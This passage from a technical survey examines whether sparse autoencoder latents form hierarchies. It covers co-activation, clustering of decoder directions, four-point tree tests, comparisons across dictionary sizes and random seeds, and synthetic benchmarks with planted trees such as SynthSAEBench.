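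Measuring co-activation over smaller inputs removes some collocations. Wittenmayer and colleagues compare activations within image patches because cows and fields often appear in the same image but less often in the same patch. Whole-image embeddings don't separate objects in this way. In one group from Grandien and colleagues' graphs, the parent responded mainly to birds against an open sky, and its children included latents for the moon and for plants. The abstracts used by Ye and colleagues have the same weakness, since topics that researchers often discuss together will co-activate. In a language model, moving from documents to tokens helps less, because each token's activation also carries information about the surrounding text.

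Changing the text is a more direct check, since a dog in a novel should still activate "animal" but not "veterinary record". *Conditional Dependence Structure* compared graphs from general web text and from biology texts, using the same network and SAEs. Some of the organization appeared in both graphs and some in only one. The shared part can still include collocations that are common in all English text. In the detailed account of the similar procedure, the clusters that survived all 30 samples were mostly grammatical, and one consisted of "has been" on its own or followed by particular words.

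## Clustering decoder directions and testing for a tree

Decoder directions stay fixed once training ends, so a tree built from them does not depend on the text that researchers later run through the network, whereas co-activation counts do. The training text may still have shaped the tree. Researchers usually build such a tree by agglomerative clustering.

### A tree from any input

Clustering needs a distance between latents. A common choice is 1 minus the cosine of their decoder directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for orthogonal ones. The procedure is short:

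1. Start with every latent in a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two closest clusters and record their distance as the height of the merge.
3. Compute the distance from the new cluster to each of the others, for example by averaging over all pairs of latents (average linkage).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one cluster remains.

Agglomerative clustering of n latents always takes n − 1 merges, and the record of those merges is a binary tree, or dendrogram. The procedure produces a tree even when the latents are unrelated, so the existence of a dendrogram is not evidence of a hierarchy.

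A dendrogram also differs from a tree of parent and child latents because every latent is a leaf, including the one for "animal", and the internal nodes are groups of latents. In the faithful animal–dog dictionary, the directions for "animal" and "dog" have a cosine of 0, so clustering treats them as no closer than two unrelated latents. Absorption raises the cosine to 0.71 because it copies the parent's direction into the child.

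Clustering works best on the fully split dictionary, which has a direction (u + wᵢ)/√2 for each species but no animal latent. Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5. The average of n of them has a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)) with the animal direction u, or 0.95 for nine species, so averaging a cluster can recover a parent direction that the dictionary lacks.

Clustering requires the children to share a large part of their directions. In the first-letter study, the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. The cosine between two such latents with nothing else in common would be 0.12², or 0.014. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have cosines of about ±0.02, so clustering would miss this pair.

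### Testing whether the distances fit a tree

The cophenetic correlation measures how well a dendrogram preserves the distances that produced it. The cophenetic distance between two latents is the height of the merge that first puts them in the same cluster, and the cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these heights and the original distances. A value of 1 means the dendrogram preserves the pattern of distances perfectly.

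The ultrametric inequality applies to the distances themselves. For any three latents p, q and r,

d(p, q) ≤ max(d(p, r), d(q, r)),

which means that the two largest of the three distances are equal. This is true of a tree whose leaves all lie equally far from the root. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) calls the condition very restrictive, and a dictionary that mixes general and specific latents would probably violate it.

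The four-point condition allows branches of different lengths. For four latents, there are three ways to form two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

d(p, q) + d(r, s), d(p, r) + d(q, s), d(p, s) + d(q, r).

On a tree, the two largest sums are equal. If the sums in descending order are S₁, S₂ and S₃, the deviation is δ = (S₁ − S₂)/2. Distances that obey the triangle inequality fit a tree if and only if δ is zero for every four points. The distance 1 − cosine suits this test because it is half the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors, and squared lengths add up along the path between two latents if each branch of the tree adds an orthogonal piece.

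Suppose there are directions for two breeds of dog and two of cat, and each is an equal mix of three orthogonal parts, one for "animal", one for the species and one for the breed. Two breeds of the same species have a cosine of 2/3, and breeds of different species have a cosine of 1/3, so the distances are 1/3 and 2/3. If dog is paired with dog and cat with cat, the two distances sum to 2/3. Each of the other two pairings gives 4/3, so δ is zero.

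Suppose four unrelated directions have cosines of 0.03 for p and q, −0.01 for r and s, 0.01 for p and r, 0.02 for q and s, −0.02 for p and s, and 0 for q and r. These values are typical for random directions in Gemma. The sums are 1.98, 1.97 and 2.02, so δ is only 0.02.

In a third case, the directions have structure but don't form a tree. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If four directions are evenly spaced on a circle, the distance is 1 between neighbors and 2 between opposites.

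| | Two dogs and two cats | Unrelated directions | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, largest first | 1.33, 1.33, 0.67 | 2.02, 1.98, 1.97 | 4, 2, 2 |
| δ | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| (S₁ − S₂)/(S₁ − S₃) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cophenetic correlation, average linkage | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The unrelated directions look almost as tree-like as the breeds by δ alone, because all their distances are close to 1. The ratio in the third row corrects for this by dividing the gap between the two largest sums by the full range of the sums. The cophenetic correlation of 0.69 is misleadingly high because average linkage fits much of the noise when there are only six distances. It should be lower for a large set of random directions.

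Physicists who look for trees in energy landscapes have the same difficulty. *Ultrametric organization of energy landscapes on random Erdős–Rényi graphs* (2026) calls a triple trivially ultrametric if its three distances are approximately equal, and notes that random points in a high-dimensional space can form such triples without any hierarchy. It counts these separately from triples that fit a multilevel tree, where two distances match and the third is clearly smaller. All the triples among the dogs and cats fit a multilevel tree, and all those among the unrelated directions are trivial.

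A single family of siblings also gives only trivial triples. In the fully split dictionary, every pair of species is 0.5 apart, although they all share a parent. The family can be detected only by comparing it with latents outside it, such as one for "table", which is at distance 1 from every species.

### Null models for decoder directions

None of these measures has a fixed value that separates a real tree from an accidental one, so researchers need null models too. The simplest null model uses evenly distributed random directions, but it is too weak a test because decoder directions vary much more along some axes than others. If their variation were concentrated in about 100 dimensions, unrelated latents would have cosines of about ±0.1 instead of ±0.02, and clustering would find closer pairs.

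A better null model draws random directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the decoder, scales them to unit length and repeats the whole analysis. This preserves the overall shape of the dictionary but removes any finer grouping. The test may be too strict, because a real hierarchy also affects the covariance, so a dictionary that fails to beat this null could still reflect a hierarchy. In the co-occurrence theory of Nava and Wyart, for example, the main axes of variation separate the broad branches.

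Another null model shuffles the labels of the latents to test whether a clustering agrees with something outside the decoder, such as co-activation. An SAE trained on an untrained network, using the same text, can also serve as a null model. It shows how much structure the text and the SAE produce when the network has learned nothing.

### The shape of a real dictionary

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used spectral clustering to group the latents, once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and once by how often they fired in the same 256-token block across 50,000 documents. This method divides items into a number of groups that the researcher chooses, without building a tree.

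The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's co-activation group from its decoder direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relation is, because with so many latents, even a weak relation would be highly significant.

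With two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other latents for English text. With three, the English group mostly split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. This resembles the top of a tree, but the researchers did not test whether the distances fit one. The groups also correspond to kinds of document, which co-activation over 256 tokens would tend to pick up.

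Li and colleagues found that the dictionary's variance along successive axes fell as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first and later layers they report. Evenly distributed random directions would therefore be a poor null model, especially in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs. Li and colleagues also compared the directions with a Gaussian of matching covariance and found them strongly clustered, again mostly in the middle layers. This is better evidence of grouping, but it doesn't show that the groups form a tree.

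They also searched the decoder directions for parallelograms, such as the one in which "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen", but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the activations of single words in an early layer, where the main axis of difference between words was word length. "Switzerland", for example, was out of line with other country names because it is long. Removing such irrelevant directions made the parallelograms much clearer. A dendrogram based on raw cosines can likewise group latents by a superficial property that dominates the distances.

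### Orthogonality and polytopes

Li and colleagues had no correct tree to compare with their groups. Park and colleagues did, because they started from WordNet and asked what geometry its categories should have in a language model's last layer. They first whiten the unembedding vectors, which means rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ(y) is the vector of token y, γ̄ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance. With a matching change to the context vectors, this leaves the model's output unchanged.

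Their theorem puts into testable form the relation described earlier, in which a child's vector is its parent's plus an orthogonal refinement. If "animal" has the vector ℓ_A and "dog" the vector ℓ_D, then in the whitened space

ℓ_A · (ℓ_D − ℓ_A) = 0,

so the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent.

The vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a polytope. For three categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, the polytope is a triangle. The theory predicts that the words in each category project to a single point, that words outside all the categories project to zero, and that the sides of the triangle are orthogonal to the parent category's vector.

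To test this on Gemma 2B, they kept the WordNet categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words have similar values far from zero. The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero across the hierarchy. The results for LLaMA-3 8B were largely the same.

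They also added a parent contrast, the vector from "plant" to "animal", to the context vector. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so many individual pairs did shift. In the last layer, the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the context, so the result follows from the geometry and does not test how the network processes animals.

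### The same geometry from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha and four colleagues found the same orthogonality and polytopes in nonsense categories and in untrained unembeddings. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of this critique, shows samples from their five lists of unrelated words, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

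The example of the invented "bleggs" and "lants" assumed exactly orthogonal token vectors. Whitening brings real token vectors closer to orthogonal, but Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be exactly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 here. Invented hierarchies should therefore satisfy the theorem up to errors of about that size.

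The polytopes are even easier to explain, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. A polytope with a few corners also spans only a few of the space's 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector has practically no chance of falling inside it. Finding separate corners for mammals, birds and fish is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents them.

Golechha and colleagues also object that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" are nearly orthogonal, although the two are opposites. This objection is weaker, because Park and colleagues represent an opposition by the difference between two vectors and do not require the vectors to point in opposite directions. If anything, their theory predicts a positive cosine, since joy and sadness are both emotions.

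### Which claims survive

Park and colleagues do not cite the critique, but their paper includes controls for the same concern. In one control, they replace the real parent with a random category, and the cosine moves far from zero. Invented categories also pass this control, as the "lant" did earlier, and Lee and colleagues give the general reason. If the child's vector is orthogonal to the random parent's vector r, the inner product of r with the child's vector minus r is −‖r‖². If the two vectors are also equally long, the cosine is −0.71 whatever the words mean.

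Shuffling the unembeddings is a better control because it gives every WordNet category an arbitrary set of words. The orthogonality remained after shuffling, which agrees with the critique. Park and colleagues attribute this to set inclusion. The child's words are also in the parent's list, so the two estimates share vectors. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The real categories still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2.

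A short calculation explains the −0.2. Suppose the shuffled words have orthogonal unit vectors, the parent has N words, and each category vector is the average of its sampled words. The parent vector's squared length is 1/(0.7N). Only 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample, so the inner product of the two category vectors is 1/N. The inner product of the parent vector with the child vector minus the parent vector is therefore 1/N − 1/(0.7N), which is negative. The corresponding cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many.

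Real categories avoid this drop because words missing from the parent's sample still point partly along the parent's vector. The 70% test therefore depends on the same fact as the earlier held-out test, in which a vector estimated from some animal words identifies others. Both tests are good evidence that the words of a category share a direction, but they are not independent.

The similarity between siblings is more specific to hierarchy. If the vectors for mammals and birds are each the animal vector plus a refinement, their cosine similarity should be clearly positive, and Park and colleagues found this for sibling categories in Gemma. Sibling categories contain mostly different words, so set inclusion cannot explain the result. After shuffling, the sibling vectors were nearly orthogonal.

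Random geometry alone does not account for these findings, but they do not show that the network has a special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart applied the 70% test to vectors from their model of word co-occurrence. The cosines were again near zero for real parents, though not exactly zero even without noise, and far from zero for shuffled parents. Text statistics alone can therefore produce vectors that pass the stricter test. The coarse-to-fine pattern from Nava and Wyart's model also appeared in Gemma with or without whitening, so whitening did not create it. The orthogonality reported by Park and colleagues disappeared without whitening.

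The theory covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of internal layers open, so applying it to SAEs requires a further step. They suggest that a dictionary with one direction for "animal" and others for its refinements would be easier to separate than one with overlapping vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", and Muchane and colleagues built their expert SAE on that idea. One could test a middle-layer dictionary similarly by estimating a parent direction from some of the latents that respond to particular animals, then checking whether it picks out the remaining animal latents better than it does in a null dictionary with the same covariance.

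## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes and random seeds

The links so far came from a single dictionary or from several trained together. Researchers can also build a hierarchy from flat dictionaries of increasing size, trained separately on the same activations. If a small dictionary has one animal latent and a larger one has similar latents for dogs, cats and birds, the natural reading is that the animal latent has split into these three children.

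O'Neill and colleagues used a simple version of this method on their embeddings of scientific abstracts. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. Like clustering, this procedure always produces a tree, because every latent has a nearest neighbor, even if their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Some latents recurred almost unchanged from one size to the next, but others shared little with their nearest neighbor in meaning or activity. The method therefore needs a way to tell when a latent has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

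### Stitching two dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and measured how adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one changed the squared reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it "novel". If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there, and they call it a "reconstruction latent". Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. They chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, based on how well each value predicted the change in error.

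Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match in the smallest with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches had cosine similarities of only about 0.3, but nearest-neighbor matching would still have made the closest one its parent. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher when this latent was active than when it was not, compared with 13% for the larger SAE.

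For the other latents, Leask and colleagues connected every pair above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. These swaps usually lowered L0, because the larger SAE represents much the same information with fewer active latents.

A latent that stitching classes as novel can still be a child of a latent in the small dictionary, as the animal–dog example shows. Suppose the small dictionary has one latent, along u. In a faithful larger dictionary, the dog latent points along w. Its cosine with u is 0, and adding it to the small dictionary removes all of the 0.05 error, so stitching classes it as novel. In an absorbed dictionary, the dog latent points along (u + w)/√2. Its cosine with u is 0.71, just above the threshold, so it counts as a refinement of "animal". Adding it changes the reconstruction of a dog from u to 2u + w, which is off by u instead of w, so the error stays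 at 0.05. A comparison by cosine therefore places "dog" under "animal" only if the dog latent has absorbed part of the animal direction.

### What a split can mean

Even a clear split has at least three possible explanations.

| Source of the split | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer structure in the network | animal | animal, dog, cat | The same children recur at still larger sizes |
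| A larger budget for the method | wide stretches of a continuous range | narrower stretches | The pieces multiply with width, and their edges move between runs |
| A combination of independent features | red, triangle | red triangle, blue square and so on | Each large latent matches two small ones |

Leask and colleagues give an example of the combination case. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, two of them active for each object. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each color-shape pair, with only one active per object. Sparsity favors the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network represents color and shape independently. A latent for red triangles then has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle", and nearest-neighbor matching assigns it to whichever is slightly closer. The link is valid in terms of activation, since every red triangle is red,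 but it doesn't show that the network has a separate feature for red triangles.

Some latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries did match several latents from smaller ones. Such a match doesn't prove that the latent is a combination, because a real child feature may have several parents, as in the example from *When Trees Are Not Enough*. Checking whether each part also occurs alone helps distinguish the two cases. "Red triangle" is a combination because triangles also occur without red, whereas "dog" is a child of "animal" because the part of the activation specific to dogs never occurs without "animal".

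The budget case arises when a feature has no natural places to divide. If a feature varies around a circle, a dictionary with four latents can divide it into quarters and one with eight can divide it into eighths. Each quarter then seems to have two children, although nothing in the network marks the boundary between them. A second run of the eight-latent dictionary might place its latents halfway between those of the first. The cosine between neighboring latents from the two runs would be 0.92, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would count the runs as agreeing even though they divide the circle differently.

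### Taking decoder directions apart

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. Bussmann and colleagues used one to compare the shared parts in flat and Matryoshka dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained theirs on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance.

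The meta-latents for the "Albert Einstein" latent covered science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Those for the Android operating system covered mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough.

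A meta-SAE finds components that directions share, and only some of these are parents, meaning categories that contain the original concept. "Scientist" is a parent of "Einstein", but "electricity" and "capital E" are not.

In principle, a meta-SAE could help distinguish a hierarchy from a combination. With far fewer meta-latents than directions, it can represent only parts that many directions share. In the fully split animal dictionary, every direction contains u, but each wᵢ appears only once, so a meta-latent along u explains only half of each direction's squared length. A direction for "red triangle" would be explained completely, because "red" and "triangle" both recur in other combinations. The overall figure of 55% doesn't distinguish these cases, because many mixtures of them could give the same average.

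The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with those of similar ordinary latents reduced the meta-SAE's accuracy only slightly. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore contain directions that a small dictionary also learns. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features.

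How much a meta-SAE finds also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a method that trains the dictionary and the meta-SAE together and penalizes any latent that the meta-SAE can reconstruct easily. In the animal–dog example, this penalty would push the dog latent away from (u + w)/√2 and toward w, even though the network stays the same.

### Parents that disappear and return

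If a feature splits because the dictionary has too few latents, the parent latent should reappear once there are enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derived this prediction from the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed basic features. Their example uses the features "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for all three, the best choice mostly represents "pet" and fires on both animals. With two, one latent represents pet plus dog and the other pet plus cat, so no latent represents pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

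They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings from two models. In the smallest SAE for a Gemini model, one latent covered the prefix "a", firing on at least 88% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still fired on "ah", but on only 24% of the examples for "ab", 34% for "ap" and 39% for "as", and other latents now covered those three. At 131,072 latents, the SAE again had a general latent, which fired on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix, alongside the specific ones.

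The smaller SAEs also had fewer active latents per input, 32 compared with 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the general latent no longer disappeared at the middle sizes. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the limit on active latents was the likely cause of the split. Chanin and colleagues also found more splitting in sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries. If width and sparsity change together across a series of dictionary sizes, we can't tell which of them produced a child latent.

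Across the series, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds new latents more than it splits old ones, at least in these embeddings, which represent whole texts rather than single tokens. For parents and children, however, the theory predicts only that a large dictionary will recover when each is active, not their exact directions. Because a child always fires with its parent, the dictionary can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and compensate by raising the parent's activation.

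The better a dictionary separates a parent from its children, the harder it is to identify their relation by comparing directions. Among the Gemini latents for prefixes that begin with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.14 at about 32,000 latents to 0.01 at 131,072.

### Changing only the random seed

Separately trained dictionaries usually start from different random weights, so some differences between dictionaries of different sizes may come from the starting weights rather than the size. To measure how large such differences can be, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs of 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one to one, maximizing total cosine similarity. They counted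 a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear meanings, so a latent that is easy to interpret will not necessarily appear again with a different seed. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% of latents matched across five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents. In a series of dictionaries of different sizes, the smaller ones are probably more repeatable than the larger ones.

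These figures provide a baseline for stitching. When Leask and colleagues compared their GPT-2 SAEs with others of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Between the 768- and 1,536-latent SAEs, 57% of the larger SAE's latents had one, so most of the apparent novelty came from the difference in size. In the Pythia dictionaries, more than half of all latents would have looked novel even with no change in size.

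Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents differed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the activation space. A synthetic test suggests that latents can be unstable when many features share a small subspace. When 20 of 100 planted features lay in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a family of related concepts occupies such a subspace, retraining may reproduce the family but not its individual members.

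A high cosine similarity could also be a coincidence in a crowded dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one dictionary at random, after which no latent had a match above 0.7. Without the rotation, matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which is the kind of check needed in the circle example. But stability depended heavily on sparsity, with 64% of latents stable when 64 were active per token and only 3% when 256 were.

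### Stable latents without stable links

A link between a parent latent and a child latent can recur under a new seed only if both latents recur. If 42% of latents recur, and parents and children do so independently, at most about 18% of links can recur. The real figure may be higher, because latents that fire often tend to be more stable across seeds, and parents usually fire often.

Two latents can both recur across runs without the hierarchical link between them recurring. Suppose one run learns the faithful animal–dog dictionary and another learns the absorbed one. The two animal latents have identical decoder directions, and the two dog latents' decoders have a cosine of 0.71. The animal encoders point along u and u − w, which also have a cosine of 0.71, and both dog encoders point along w. Both latents therefore count as shared under the definition used by Paulo and Belrose. But the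 animal latent covers 100% of the dog latent's activations in the faithful dictionary and none of them in the absorbed one.

Summary statistics of a graph are even weaker evidence. The flat TopK dictionary that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP gave about 3,000 links among 2,100 latents. Two random graphs with those same counts would share only two links on average. Average depth or coverage can likewise remain stable while the parents and children change.

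Two dictionaries can have similar summary scores but few closely matching latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the latents converge as the amount of data grows, under several conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of features. The faithful and absorbed dictionaries show how an objective based on reconstruction alone can fail that condition.

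There is less direct evidence about links. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that estimate how latents in one layer affect those in the next. When Li transferred a graph between SAEs with different seeds, much of it disappeared once each SAE kept only the latents it had selected itself. The missing part involved latents just below the TopK cutoff. These graphs don't show parent–child links, but coverage has the same weakness because it counts a parent just below the cutoff as completely inactive.

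### What repeated training can prove

Retraining can show that a link between features was an accident of one run, but it gives much weaker evidence that a link belongs to the network, because a method's bias also repeats. For example, a gated tree has full coverage for every seed. An L1 penalty encourages absorption in every run, so a link's absence can be as reproducible as a real link.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started out the same. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction as a weighted average of reference points from the data. Earlier work had reported that these SAEs were unusually stable, but all its runs started with the same decoder directions. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starts, two archetypal dictionaries were still about 0.35 apart in cosine distance after 50 million tokens, compared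 with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report a related problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all used the same seed, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

Some designs are more stable even with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, including one with nested sparsity levels:

| Design | Average active latents | Stable latents | Variance explained |
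|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 83% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 89% |
| Nested sparsity levels | 64 | 72% | 88% |

The nested design may be more stable because it finds more of the network's own features, or because its extra constraints allow fewer solutions. The L1 result is a reason to be cautious about the first explanation, because the L1 dictionary is the most stable in the table but also has the poorest reconstruction and uses the penalty for which the theory of absorption is clearest.

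An untrained network is a stronger control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is good evidence that latents' stability depends on what the network learned. Researchers could test links the same way by retraining the dictionaries on both networks and counting how many parent–child pairs recur in each. A method that imposes its own tree could produce many recurring pairs even in the untrained network.

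## Tests on synthetic activations with a planted hierarchy

Comparison with an untrained network can show whether links depend on what a network learned, but not which links are correct, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. With synthetic activations, researchers choose the features, including which are parents of which, and write a program that generates activation vectors from them. They then train an SAE on the vectors and compare its latents with the chosen features. Every feature in this test really is a fixed direction, so an SAE that fails it is unlikely to work on a real network. Success is weaker evidence, since a real network may not resemble the generator.

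### How a generator plants a tree

The most complete generator is the one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for SynthSAEBench. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random unit-length direction for each feature, then adjust the directions to reduce their overlap.
2. For each input, draw a normally distributed random number for every feature. A feature is a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold, such as 1.64 for a feature that should fire 5% of the time. Correlations among the numbers make some features fire together more often than chance.
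3. Draw a strength for each candidate.
4. Switch off every child whose parent is inactive.
5. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random and switch off the others.
6. Scale each child's strength by its parent's, so that a dog feature is stronger when the animal feature is.
7. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant offset.

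Steps 4 and 5 make children rarer, so the generator raises their rates in step 2 to compensate. For "dog" to fire on 5% of inputs when "animal" fires on 20%, "dog" must be a candidate on 25% of all inputs, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Sibling exclusion requires a further increase. Without this compensation, planting a hierarchy would also change how common the features are, and either change could explain a difference in the results.

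Step 6 makes absorption easier, because one latent along a fixed mixture of the two directions can then reconstruct both fairly well.

Which latent counts as correct also depends on the generator. In SynthSAEBench, the dog feature is w, the part that dogs add to "animal", so a latent along u + w has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. In the generator that Zhang and colleagues used for their theory of absorption, each child's direction already includes u, so the same latent could be correct.

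### Two trees with 20 features

Earlier generators were much smaller. Bussmann and colleagues extended the four-feature toy model of absorption to a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, where a child can fire only when its parent does. They trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, each with 20 latents. In the flat SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, with slight overlap between each latent and the wrong features. But this test was easy because the number of latents matched the number of features, and they tuned the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity to the true average of 1.23 active features.

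*From Flat to Hierarchical* adapted this tree to test matching-pursuit SAEs. The adapted tree has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Those three fire 20% of the time and the other eight 5%. The parents exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so every input contains exactly one parent and at most one child. The strengths vary independently, and another setting makes siblings' directions overlap.

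When siblings had no overlap or a modest one (a correlation of 0.3), the matching-pursuit SAE recovered every direction and activation. Flat SAEs absorbed the parents throughout. The Matryoshka SAE did worse than in its original test, perhaps partly because training lasted 15,000 steps instead of 40,000. It avoided absorption only in some runs, and in those it gave siblings negatively correlated directions. With no overlap, two of the four runs shown failed outright. At a correlation of 0.9, even the matching-pursuit SAE no longer reproduced the overlap between siblings, although it kept parents and children apart.

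The comparison also favored matching pursuit by putting it under less of the sparsity pressure that causes absorption. The other SAEs had to match the true average of 1.36 active latents per input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the matching-pursuit SAE instead kept adding latents until the remaining error was small or its choice of latents stopped changing.

### SynthSAEBench

The standard SynthSAEBench data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbor is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would cause a similar overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

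The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features have no parents or children. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so some hedging is likely. It is this small because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to capture.

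Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. They paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosines between their directions. They also treated each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembled and computed its F1 score.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier can find most of what the SAEs missed. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the SAE score is an average over latents. Two latents that track the same feature both count toward it, and a feature that no latent tracks does not lower it.

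Matching-pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor F1 and poor alignment with the true features. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but the matching-pursuit SAE explained more, while its feature-recovery scores fell. Its encoder fits each new latent to the residual, so it can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. The 20-feature tree could not reveal this weakness, because 20 directions fit into 20 dimensions without accidental overlap.

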